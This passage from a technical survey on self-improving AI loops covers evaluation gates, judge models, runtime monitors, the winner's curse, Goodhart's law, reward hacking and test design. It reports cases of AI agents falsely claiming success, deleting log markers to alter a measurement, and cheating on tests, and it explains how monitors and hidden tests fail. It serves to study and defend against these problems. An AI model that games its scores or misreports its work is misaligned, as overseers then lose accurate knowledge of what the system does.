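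In an earlier version of the control task, 17 percent of the changes the judge accepted had achieved nothing. The harness had been cutting off part of the judge's input, and the errors disappeared once the judge received the full input and the exact edits.

This supports the view that the judge lacked information rather than ability on the main task. But the control task is also much easier, since counting words takes less skill than predicting what visitors will do. A cleaner comparison would have kept the main task and shown the judge the simulator's formula.

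Some commercial tools already work within this limit. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a command that keeps the agent working until a condition is met. After each turn, a small model reads the conversation and decides whether to stop. This model cannot run commands or open files, so Anthropic advises users to choose conditions that the agent's own output can demonstrate, such as all tests passing. Such a condition resembles the control task, while "more customers sign up" would resemble the main task unless the agent could fetch the real figures.

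*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, directly tested how much judges gain from being able to inspect the result. Models judged 516 recorded attempts at searching the web, managing files and databases, and editing office documents. Two of the models judged the attempts both with and without inspection tools. The tools raised the F1 score, which reaches 100 only if a judge recognises every success and never accepts a failure, from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5 mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. With the tools, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger and more expensive model that had the best score without them, 75.1. More reasoning effort did not reliably improve the scores.

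A judge may not use all the information it is given. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied customer-service agents that falsely claimed success, for example by telling a customer that a refund had gone through when the database had no record of one. Five judge models read the full record of each conversation, including tool responses, and some also received the exact task specification. The study measured how often a judge rated a false claim of success as more suspicious than a true one. Guessing would score 0.5, and no judge scored above 0.65. The judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave too much weight to a confident closing message. Newer models may do better, but the result suggests that information alone is not enough.

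Instructions can affect whether a model notices failures. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) showed a small model only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. The model flagged between 34 and 76 percent of runs with planted faults that left the reply unchanged, but it flagged correct runs just as often because the text it read was the same. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every one of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. Advani had tried a similar instruction with little effect, but Mohammadi's scripted support desk may have been easier to check.

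### How far the website experiment goes

In the runs gated on sign-ups, the agent's feedback included how many sign-ups each change had gained or lost. These numbers could have helped the agent propose better changes, separately from any benefit of the better gate. Park and Choi therefore repeated the runs and told the agent only whether the gate had accepted each change. Sign-ups ended at 110 on average, compared with 113 when the agent saw the numbers. Most of the benefit thus seems to have come from the gate, although three runs are too few to rule out a modest effect of the numbers.

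Measuring an outcome such as sign-ups protects a loop from overrating its own changes, but someone still has to choose the right outcome, and sign-ups are a proxy score too. When the agent removed an email verification step, the simulator recorded seven more sign-ups and counted the change as an improvement. The judge had rejected the change because it would inflate the number of unverified accounts. A company that wanted real customers might well agree with the judge, so at least one of the judge's recorded errors is debatable.

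The experiment was a pilot with one open-ended task, one model as the agent and one as the judge. The researchers changed their main measure after drafting their plan. The draft counted an accepted change as an error only if it left sign-ups exactly the same. All three gates would then have had an error rate of zero, because every harmful change they let through on the main task had reduced sign-ups. The new definition is more sensible, and the researchers report results under both. The simulated visitors also responded at once and without noise. On a real website, a gate would need time and many visitors to tell a small gain from chance, and a strict rule could reject real improvements in the meantime.

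### Programs that run without their author

The website agent had no access to its own results, but the programs that Cao, Deng and Kersting studied often had access to theirs. The researchers asked whether the agents that wrote these programs had made any use of that access.

An agent writes a program for a task and improves it over several rounds. The finished program then runs without a model choosing each action. In some versions of the experiment, the agent also has to write runtime checks, code that tests the program's assumptions at every step. If the evidence contradicts an assumption at least three times, and more often than it confirms the assumption, the check raises an alarm that calls the agent back.

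The five tasks were two arcade games (Seaquest and Kangaroo), the survival game Craftax, adding and removing servers as the load on an online service changes, and compiling a daily report from simulated apps in the AppWorld test suite. OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote the programs for the main results.

The researchers then froze each program and changed its environment. For example, they swapped the submarine's up and down controls or made new servers slower to start. Most of the changes came from separate Codex sessions that had not seen the programs. The researchers tried to keep only changes that left the task possible.

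If J⁰ is a program's average score before a change and J⁻ its average over ten episodes after it, the program has failed when

J⁻ < ½ J⁰

A submarine program that normally makes two rescues per episode has therefore failed if it averages less than one. A failure counted as detected if the checks raised an alarm in at least half of the ten episodes. To measure repair, the researchers called the agent back after every failure, whether or not the checks had raised an alarm, and did not tell it what had changed. The repair succeeded if the revised program scored at least ½ J⁰. Measuring detection and repair separately shows which undetected failures the agent could have fixed if it had been called.

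### Failures without an alarm

For comparison, Cao and colleagues used a simple outcome rule that raises an alarm when an episode has fewer than half the program's usual number of successes. An alarm counts as needless here if the environment had changed but the program still worked.

| Task | Failures | Missed by the agent's checks | Missed by the outcome rule | Needless alarms from the agent's checks | Needless alarms from the outcome rule |
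|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 168 | 52% | 7% | 23% | 11% |
| Kangaroo | 22 | 55% | 9% | 8% | 0% |
| Online service | 25 | 64% | 8% | 13% | 0% |
| AppWorld | 28 | 89% | not available | 0% | not available |
| Craftax | 8 | 0% | 25% | 32% | 7% |

The outcome rule was bound to do well, because it almost repeats the definition of a failure. It also had 20 normal episodes for estimating the usual number of successes, and the agent's checks had no such data. Still, the rule takes only one line of code, and an agent could have written something like it wherever the program can count its own successes. That isn't possible in AppWorld, where the program cannot check whether its report is correct.

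The exact percentages are uncertain because a few changes caused most of the failures. When all the programs written under the standard instructions are pooled, the share of missed failures could be as low as 40 percent in Seaquest and 8 percent in Kangaroo. The whole range is above one half only in AppWorld, where it runs from 73 to 93 percent. The AppWorld result initially had a different weakness, because the researchers chose its failure criterion after two earlier ones produced too few failures. They then repeated the test with the criterion set in advance and 16 new programs, whose checks missed 95 percent of the failures. Craftax is an exception, but its result rests on eight failures, and its checks raised many false alarms.

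Codex repaired 69 of the 77 unreported failures in Seaquest, all 37 in the online service and all 55 in AppWorld. These counts include programs without any checks. The Seaquest programs had fallen to 5 percent of their original performance and recovered to 81 percent. The figures exclude one Seaquest change that the researchers treated as impossible because no program could complete the task under it. If Codex could not have repaired the failures from that change, the share of Seaquest failures that were both unreported and repairable would fall from 64 to 47 percent.

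### Why the checks missed so much

One of the submarine programs checked that touching a diver added one to the number of divers on board. In a changed version of the game, divers swam away whenever the submarine came close. The program's assumptions about touching a diver were still true, but the submarine never touched one, so the check had nothing to test. Rescues fell from 3.6 per episode to zero, and no alarm went off in ten episodes.

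The loop had given the agent no reason to write a better check, because it kept new versions of a program based only on their task score. The environment also stayed the same throughout development, so nothing happened that would have shown the value of a good check. More rounds of improvement helped somewhat. In the online service, the share of missed failures fell from 95 to 79 and then 64 percent over three generations of programs.

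The programs' records contained evidence of the failure. When Cao and colleagues added 32 randomly chosen statistics from those records to the existing checks, the misses fell to 4 percent in both Seaquest and the online service, and to 15 percent in Kangaroo. Because the statistics were chosen at random, an agent would not have needed to guess what was going to change.

The researchers then added a paragraph to the instructions for new Codex sessions. It explained that the program would run alone in an environment that might change, and that the agent could return to repair it only if a check failed. The share of missed failures fell from 69 to 6 percent in Seaquest and from 95 percent to zero in AppWorld. The researchers had predicted in writing that the checks would still miss at least 30 percent of failures in Seaquest and half in AppWorld.

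In Seaquest, all 16 programs written under the new instructions set a deadline for progress, such as delivering the next group of divers within a certain time, while none of the 16 written under the old instructions did. The other checks were no better than before, and without the deadlines the new programs would have missed 70 percent of the failures. Divers swimming away would cause a missed deadline, as would almost anything else that stops the rescues.

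A deadline needs an outcome the program can access. In AppWorld, the new programs instead obtained the same information in two ways and compared the answers. For example, one check filtered a complete list and compared the result with the app's own filtered list. An agent can therefore sometimes detect faults without access to the outcome, but only faults that make the two answers disagree.

Codex had already been told in the old AppWorld instructions that the program would run unattended and that a failed check would raise an alarm, so information about deployment was not enough. The new paragraph added the information that nothing else would call for help, but it also added advice to include checks that fail when the program can no longer do its job, "whatever the reason". The experiment cannot separate the effects of these two additions, so it does not show that Codex only needed a reason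 to look for failures.

The paragraph did little to help weaker models. In AppWorld, the share of failures missed fell from 94 to 84 percent for Qwen3.8-27B but rose from 86 to 100 percent for gemma-4-31B. It also rose from 51 to 87 percent for Mistral-Medium-3.5, but half of that model's earlier programs had raised an alarm every day, so they caught failures without detecting anything.

### What false alarms cost

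When the researchers asked Codex to monitor every kind of object in Seaquest and the range of every number, its monitors caught all the failures but also raised an alarm in 99.8 percent of normal episodes. Catching every failure therefore didn't show that the monitors could tell failures from normal episodes. Telling the agent to test its monitor on normal episodes first made almost no difference. Every monitor passed the agent's own test, typically on six recordings, and then raised alarms almost constantly in the full evaluation.

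Cao and colleagues also built a general monitor, which learned the normal range of many statistics from 20 ordinary runs. It missed at most 18 percent of failures in Seaquest, Kangaroo and the online service. But it also reacted to harmless changes, raising an alarm in 52 to 69 percent of cases where the program still worked.

To test whether this trade was worthwhile, the researchers replayed ten-day deployments in which the environment changed just before day 4 and the agent could be called back once. The table covers deployments in which the program failed. A value of 1 means the program achieved as much as it would have without the change.

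| What calls the agent | Seaquest | Online service |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| The agent's checks | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| General monitor | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| A call on the day of the change | 0.86 | 0.83 |

A perfect repairer would have raised the second row by only 0.01 and 0.03, because the calls usually came at the wrong time or not at all. In 24 of the 61 Seaquest deployments, the checks had used up the one permitted call before anything changed. If false alarms had not used up the call, the Seaquest value would have been 0.60 instead of 0.46. Much of the harm therefore came from the one-call limit.

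For the online service, the researchers could also include the changes that did no damage and subtract a penalty for each call. If the penalty equals one day of normal work, the general monitor still scores higher than the agent's checks, 0.81 to 0.70. It loses this advantage once the penalty reaches about 3.7 days. Where the program had kept working, the monitor's calls produced a small net loss even with the one-day penalty.

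Calling a repair agent can damage a program as well as waste time. In AppWorld, Codex's repairs left one program in 58 unable to do its original job properly. Each of the three open models did this in about a fifth to a quarter of its repair sessions. A sensitive alarm therefore makes more sense when the agent it calls is good at repairs.

The AppWorld programs written with the extra paragraph had the best balance. Their checks raised no alarms on normal days, and the value of the failing deployments was 0.90, the same as with a call on the day of the change, compared with 0.36 under the old instructions. But the new programs were about three times as long, and their reports were correct on 96 percent of normal days instead of 100. A loop that selects only on the task score would therefore rank them lower and could discard the better checks.

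A loop that rewarded detection directly might avoid this, for instance by planting faults during development and scoring the checks on them, but the researchers did not test one. They let some Codex sessions try their Seaquest checks on five changed versions of the game. When the game was then changed in new ways, those checks missed 17 percent of the failures, compared with 6 percent for checks written with the paragraph alone. The difference may be due to chance, but practice on known faults evidently did not make the checks better at catching unfamiliar ones.

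## Why every accepted step can look right while the result gets worse

Most of the failures so far had an identifiable cause, such as a wrong label, an exploitable judge or a bug in the harness. But a score can also mislead when nothing is broken. Every measurement contains some error, and a loop that keeps the highest of many scores tends to keep candidates whose scores were raised by that error, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

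### The best of 100 candidates

Write a candidate's score S as its true value J plus an error E:

S = J + E

Suppose the true values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The errors are also normal, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and are independent of the true values. The loop scores 100 candidates and keeps the one with the highest score.

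The variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a variance of 1² + 2² = 5 and a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is about 2.51 × 2.24 = 5.6.

A standard rule for normal variables gives the real part of that score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, apply it to models that learn to predict human preferences:

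average J, given S = s: s × Var(J) / (Var(J) + Var(E)) = s × 1/5

True values account for a fifth of the variance in the scores, so on average a fifth of any score is real. The winner's true value is about 1.1, and the other 4.5 points are error. The same calculation works for other numbers of candidates:

| Candidates | Winning score | True value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 2.75 |
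| 100 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |
| 1,000 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 5.80 |

Selection still helps, because a candidate picked at random would have an average true value of 0. A more accurate test would help more. Using four times as many test questions, with independent errors, halves the standard deviation of the error. The best of 100 would then have a lower score, 3.5, but a higher true value, 1.8.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in loops where small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. They compared each loop's final score with its accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection. The score was 13 to 20 points too high when the loop selected on 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points too high when it selected on 256. Many published results may be similarly inflated. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*,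 examined 90 studies of self-improving systems and found that only 60 percent reported results on tasks not used for selection.

### Harmful changes that pass the gate

The calculation so far compares candidates only with one another, but a loop also compares them with the current version. Most changes to a working system may make it worse. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4 to 39 percent of later rewrites improved on the version they were meant to replace.

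Suppose every proposed change lowers the true value by one point, and the comparison that tests it has a normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. A change looks like an improvement only if the error exceeds one point in its favour, which happens about 16 percent of the time. The accepted changes have an average error of 1.53 points, so each appears to gain about half a point. The log shows a series of gains, although every accepted change made the system one point worse.

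Testing more changes per round speeds up the decline. If the loop tests four such changes per round with independent errors, the chance of accepting at least one rises from 16 to 50 percent. Hu and Tang prove a general version of this result for loops that draw fresh test questions every round. Their proof assumes that all the proposals are equally bad. They saw performance decline in exploratory runs, but not in their preregistered study.

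### Errors that last from one round to the next

The size of the gap also depends on whether errors disappear between rounds. Suppose the loop in the first example runs for ten rounds. In each round, it picks the best of 100 changes to the current version, and the effects of the chosen changes add up.

| Type of error | True value after ten rounds | Last reported score |
|---|---|---|
| New errors every round | 11.2 | 15.7 |
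| Each version inherits earlier errors | 11.2 | 56.1 |

If the errors are new each round, they don't carry over to the next, so the last score is still only 4.5 points too high. Errors persist when the evaluator overrates some feature and later versions keep that feature. The excess then grows by 4.5 points per round and reaches 45. As with the judge that favoured stock phrases, adding more test questions would not remove this excess.

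Most loops reuse the same test questions, so a version that won partly by luck keeps its lucky score, and later candidates have to beat it. A candidate that does not share the luck needs a larger real improvement to be accepted. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. It protects the loop from some false improvements but may also make it reject real ones. With 16 questions, the measured gains of changes accepted against a previously selected version were 5.2 points too high, whereas the model for fresh questions predicted an overstatement of 9.7 points. The smaller overstatement is consistent with lock-in, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

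### A few enormous errors

Normally distributed errors are rarely extreme. In heavy-tailed distributions, very large values are rare but not negligible. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that heavy-tailed error can remove the entire benefit of selection. They assume that the error is independent of the true value. If the error also has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, then as the required score rises, the average true value of the candidates that reach it returns to that of a random candidate. If the error has light tails and the true value has no upper limit, the average keeps rising instead.

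Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 triggers a bug in the scoring code that adds between hundreds and millions of points, regardless of quality. The other candidates are as before. With 100 candidates, probably none will trigger the bug, and the winner's true value averages about 1.0, so a short trial would look fine. With 1,000, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will trigger it, and the average falls to 0.5. With 10,000, the winner almost always wins because of the bug, and its true value averages 0.

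Kwa and colleagues found that the scores from two open reward models were mostly consistent with light tails. Speed-ups look more dangerous, because a kernel that skips the work can finish in almost no time and score an enormous ratio. A score with a fixed maximum, such as a percentage, cannot have heavy tails. But the loop in the help-desk example optimised the percentage of tickets closed and still produced a worse assistant, so heavy tails cannot be the only cause of decline.

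### Errors that grow as quality falls

The help-desk assistant closed more tickets by doing things that left more problems unsolved. Its error was therefore not independent of the true value. If C is the covariance between them (a measure of how they vary together), the rule for normal variables becomes

average J, given S = s: s × (Var(J) + C) / (Var(J) + Var(E) + 2C)

With no covariance, the fraction is 1/5, as before. If C is −1.5, the candidates with the errors that inflate their scores most tend to be the worst, and the fraction becomes −0.5/2, or −1/4. The best of 100 candidates then scores 3.5 on average, but its true value averages −0.9, which is worse than a random pick and would fall further with more candidates.

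This reversal cannot happen when true values and errors are normally distributed and true values vary more than errors do (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*). Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case with heavy-tailed errors in which large errors accompany low true values, and selection drives the true value towards its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*) call Goodhart's law weak when raising the score further does not help the goal, and strong when it does harm.

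### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a measure can come apart from the goal.

| Variant | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting high scores also selects favourable errors | The best of 100 candidates above |
| Extremal | High scores lie outside the range where the measure worked | A model learns that longer answers are better, which stops being true at some length |
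| Causal | The optimiser changes the measure without changing what made it informative | A prompt adds a judge's favourite phrases to every explanation |
| Adversarial | An agent with different aims exploits the measure | People breed cobras to collect a reward for dead ones |

The regressional problem affects any imperfect measure, but it is also the easiest to correct. Someone who knows the two variances can divide the winning score by five. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes extremal failure as especially worrying, because behaviour can change sharply with little warning. A test on ordinary cases may show a good relationship between score and goal up to the point where that relationship fails.

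The variants often occur together, and some cases are hard to classify. The coding agent that deleted its log markers changed a measurement without changing its behaviour, which is causal failure. The failure would be adversarial only if we treated the agent as having its own aims.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

The selection model describes average outcomes. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is safe whatever the optimiser does. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. Let S(π) be the proxy reward that policy π can expect, and J(π) the true reward. The proxy is hackable if some pair of policies satisfies

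S(π′) > S(π) and J(π′) < J(π)

If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

One of their examples is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, and the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone. This proxy is unhackable because any change that raises it gains at least one point in those two rooms and loses at most one in the kitchen, so the true reward can't fall. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because switching from cleaning the other two rooms to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy from 0 to 1 while the true reward falls from 2 to 1.

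The first proxy stops being safe if the robot can also act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten earns a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9. If it switches to always cleaning the attic and never the kitchen, the proxy reward rises to 1 and the true reward falls to 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable when every random policy is available. Unless one of the two rewards is the same for all policies, an unhackable proxy must rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. This is because both expected rewards are weighted sums of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If two such sums rank some policies differently, small adjustments to a policy can raise one and lower the other. Restricting the robot to nearly optimal policies doesn't help.

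The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. For a finite list of policies with different behaviour, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, but the proof of this builds the proxy from the true reward, which designers usually can't compute.

A hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. The definition counts any pair of policies, even if no realistic search would move from one to the other, and Skalse and colleagues call it arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead uses the starting policy as the reference. It requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy, and counts hacking only when optimisation leaves the true reward lower than at the start. This is closer to what a developer would call a failure, but it can miss lost progress. If the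 help-desk assistant had fallen from solving 61 percent of problems to 56, this definition would not have counted the drop as hacking, because the assistant would still have been above its starting point of 55.

### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation can go before the true result falls. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model's scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They trained smaller reward models on preference labels from this model, then optimised a language model against those proxies.

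They used two methods. Best-of-n generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. The gold reward followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

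The constants α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β 0.25, the peak would be at d = 2, which means picking the best of about 150 answers. Losing the whole gain would take about 24 million answers per question, so best-of-n overoptimises slowly.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the decline. Independent normal error can't explain a decline, since it only makes the true gain smaller than the measured one. The researchers attribute most of the decline to extremal failure, in which the optimised answers become unlike those the proxy was trained on.

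The formulas also suggest that collecting new preferences and retraining the proxy during optimisation would reduce the decline but would not remove its regressional part. The gold standard was a model, so the experiment could not measure how far that model's scores differed from what people want.

Later work extended the curves. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data. With M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, the achievable true gain grows roughly as

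√min(log M, K)

Beyond a certain distance, more optimisation brings no gain without more data, and the gain grows slowly as data is added. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, increasing M from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40 percent. Aouad and colleagues compare the process to using noisy comparisons to pick the best of many draws from a normal distribution, much like the example of the 100 candidates.

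These curves describe language models optimised against learned rewards, so their constants do not apply to loops that edit code. The pattern is similar, though, in the kernel optimisers, whose visible gains exceeded their real gains by more as searches got longer.

### No gate is right about every change

All these results assume an imperfect score. Moser and colleagues ask whether a perfect gate could exist. It would have to accept only real improvements (soundness), accept all of them (completeness), and halt on every proposal.

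They prove that no such gate exists, even for a very simple goal. A program has a true score of 1 if it halts and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise its score is 0. Let the current program p output 0, so its score is 0. Now consider a candidate q that contains the gate's code and works as follows:

1. Run the gate on the proposal to replace p with q.
2. If the gate accepts, output 0.
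3. If the gate rejects, output 1.

If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0, so the gate has accepted something that is not an improvement. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement. Step 1 requires q to refer to its own code, which is always possible by Kleene's recursion theorem, a classical result in computability theory.

The theorem also rules out a gate that flips coins and is wrong at most a third of the time on each proposal. If such a gate existed, another program could work through every possible sequence of flips and take the more likely verdict. That program would be a perfect gate, which cannot exist. Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for a proposer to write q on purpose, but q still exists. The theorem does not cover a gate that asks a person, though the person may still be wrong.

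Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which says that no program can decide any non-trivial question about what arbitrary programs compute. Their result is also a worst case, so a gate that fails on this strange candidate might work well on every change a real proposer would suggest.

### Ten tasks under a time limit

The second result doesn't depend on a trick program and is closer to ordinary practice. A system has ten tasks. The gate counts only the tasks it solves within a time limit, while the true score counts every task it eventually solves. The first version solves all ten, but takes longer than the limit on each. Each update gets the system to solve one more task within the limit, but makes it fail another that it had been solving slowly.

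| Version | Correct and in time (measured score) | Correct but too late | Wrong | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The gate measures its own score perfectly, and it accepts every update because the system does solve one more task within the time limit. Although no deception is involved, the gate can't detect the damage because a slow correct answer and a wrong answer both count as 0.

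The starting point is artificial, because a developer whose system scored 0 out of 10 would probably check whether the time limit was too short. But it is easy to imagine a milder version, in which a coding agent gets faster on common problems and gives up on the hard ones that used to take it an hour.

The construction shows that drift can happen but doesn't show that it usually does. Moser and colleagues also prove that limits on testing restore some guarantees. If the loop has a finite number of proposals and runs each for a fixed time, it can always find an improvement in the measured score when one exists, and it will never accept a change that doesn't raise that score. The self-referring program fails under these conditions because running the gate would exceed the time limit. But the guarantee covers only the measured score, and all five updates in the table satisfy it.

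Testing again with a limit longer than the delay exposes the problem, as the six versions then score 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5. Moser and colleagues therefore suggest a short limit for everyday rounds and an occasional test with a longer one. The longer test can still miss answers that arrive after its limit, and nobody yet knows how quickly drift could grow if the proposer adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

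### Accepting only proven improvements

A gate can avoid false acceptances by requiring a proof that the new version has a higher true score, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does. If the proof system is sound, every accepted change is an improvement by the stated definition.

Such a gate misses some real improvements because they can't be proved. Suppose the current program searches the whole numbers for one with a certain property and outputs 1 if it finds one. If no such number exists, the program runs forever and scores 0. Replacing it with a program that immediately outputs 1 would then be an improvement, but proving this requires proving that the search will never succeed. For some properties, the proof system contains no such proof.

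Moser and colleagues show that every gate of this kind misses infinitely many improvements. A computer could list everything the gate accepts by checking all possible proofs one by one, but no computer can list all the real improvements and nothing else, so the two sets must differ.

Gates that rely on statistical evidence face a related trade-off when a loop runs indefinitely. A gate with a fixed 1 percent chance of accepting a harmful change would let through about one in every hundred harmful proposals, so the total risk would grow without limit. To keep the total risk finite, the gate has to become stricter over time, and *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) shows that this can conflict with accepting an unlimited number of improvements.

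## Which tests should decide, and how often the loop may consult them

No gate can judge every change correctly, but designers can choose which score it uses and who sees that score. In many of the earlier cases, the proposer worked towards the same score that the gate used to select changes and the developers reported at the end. Using a separate test for each of these purposes exposes failures that a single score hides.

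### Three tests and a check on the real outcome

The *visible score* is for the proposer, which may consult it freely and study individual failures. The *hidden score* comes from items the proposer cannot see, and the gate uses it to decide what to keep. The sealed test runs only after the loop has finished. A fourth, rarer measurement covers the real outcome, such as whether a help desk's customers had their problems solved.

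| Measurement | Who uses it | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible score | Proposer, at any time | Crashes and plain mistakes | Memorised answers and exploits |
| Hidden score | Gate, for each candidate | Changes that work only on visible items | Errors it shares with the visible score, and fit to its own noise |
| Sealed test | Developers, once | A hidden test that has worn out | Errors that all three tests share |
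| Real outcome | Developers, occasionally | A wrong idea of the target | Small or slow changes |

AIDE² has the first two levels. *Fin-RSI* (2026), a library for agents that write financial programs, has an example of the third. After the agent delivers a program, a hidden grader compares it with a reference, and the verdict never enters a prompt. Programs that passed every check but were wrong are classed separately as "accepted but wrong". The held-out tasks require trading rules that no development task uses, which is a harder test than new data for a familiar rule.

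*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) used all three levels on a loop that rewrites an agent's scaffold. The search used 45 tasks, the choice of which version to keep used 10 others, and the final evaluation used 34 more. The selected versions scored between 1.4 points below and 1.2 points above the original scaffold. The paper attributes this to overfitting to the search tasks. That is plausible, but 10 tasks are also very few for choosing a version, and a real gain of several points could easily go undetected on 34.

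Hiding a test doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing, and it doesn't correct faulty labels like those in the tax case. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems that were easy to cheat on, for instance by writing the expected answers into the program. A judge model was good at detecting unambiguous cheating, and held-out tests improved detection very little.

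A second evaluator of a different kind can help. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models against one judge and evaluated them with a panel of three judges from different model families. They distinguish exploiting the judge from exploiting gaps in the rubric. New judges are a good defence against exploitation of the training judge, but they may all miss the same thing if they receive the same incomplete rubric.

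### How many items a test needs

Suppose a version passes a share p of a test with n items. If the items are a random sample of the tasks that matter, the standard error of the score, its typical distance from the true pass rate, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

At a pass rate of 70 percent, this comes to 10.5 points with 19 items and 2.3 points with 400.

A gate compares two scores that both contain error. If each version runs on its own items, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large as that of a single score. If the designers want an 80 percent chance of accepting a real gain and at most a 2.5 percent chance of accepting a useless change, the gain has to be about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference.

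Running both versions on the same items makes the comparison more precise, because items that both pass or both fail cancel out. If the versions get different results on a share d of the items, the standard error of the difference is roughly √(d/n). The last column assumes d is 10 percent.

| Items | Standard error of one score | Detectable gain, different items | Detectable gain, same items |
|---|---|---|---|
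| 19 | 10.5 points | 42 points | none |
| 400 | 2.3 points | 9.1 points | 4.4 points |
| 2,000 | 1.0 point | 4.1 points | 2.0 points |

A version that already passes 70 percent cannot gain 42 points. The paired test is no more useful with 19 items, because 10 percent of them is about two, and a fair coin lands heads twice in a row one time in four. To meet the 2.5 percent standard, the new version would have to win on six items and lose on none (0.5⁶ is about 0.016). If the old version passed 13 of the 19, the new one would have to fix every remaining failure.

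All but one of the held-out sets in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* were even smaller, with four to eight cases. The developers skip the held-out test for suites of fewer than 20 cases, which is reasonable because the test would detect only gross failures.

A small test can let a harmful change through, as in a case described in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026). A gate that accepted any higher score compared two versions of a programming agent on 40 problems. The new version did better on four, worse on two and the same on 34. A fair coin gives at least four heads in six tosses about a third of the time, so this was hardly evidence of improvement. The gate accepted the change, an instruction to stop once the agent's program would pass the first example in the problem description. On 300 other problems, the average share of test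 cases passed fell from 75.1 to 67.0 percent.

Repeating runs reduces a different source of error, which is that a language model may pass an item on one run and fail it on the next. At a 70 percent pass rate, the total variance per item is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Suppose 0.06 of that comes from variation between runs. Two runs of an unchanged version on 19 items would then typically differ by about 8 points, and two five-run averages by 3.6. But the standard error of the score as an estimate for new tasks would fall only from 10.5 to 9.2 points. Repeated runs can therefore help determine whether a change improves performance on these 19 items, but finding out whether it helps on others requires more items.

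The designers should fix the number of runs in advance and average all of them. If they keep only the best run, as Anthropic's agents did with their seeds, each extra run gives them another chance at a lucky score.

### How a hidden test wears out

These calculations assume that nobody has used the test to develop the candidate. That is true of the first candidate, but the gate's result determines which version the loop builds on, so the next candidate depends slightly on the hidden items. After many rounds of checks on the same items, the surviving version will contain some changes that passed only because they happened to suit those items.

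*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that shows how much a series of scores can reveal about a test's hidden labels. A contestant with no knowledge of the task submits many sets of random answers to a test with 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels. The contestant keeps the submissions that score above half and, for each item, takes the majority vote among them. Each kept submission agrees with the labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. By a rough calculation, 1,000 submissions would raise the score to about 61 percent, while accuracy on new items would stay at 50 percent. The inflation grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of labels.

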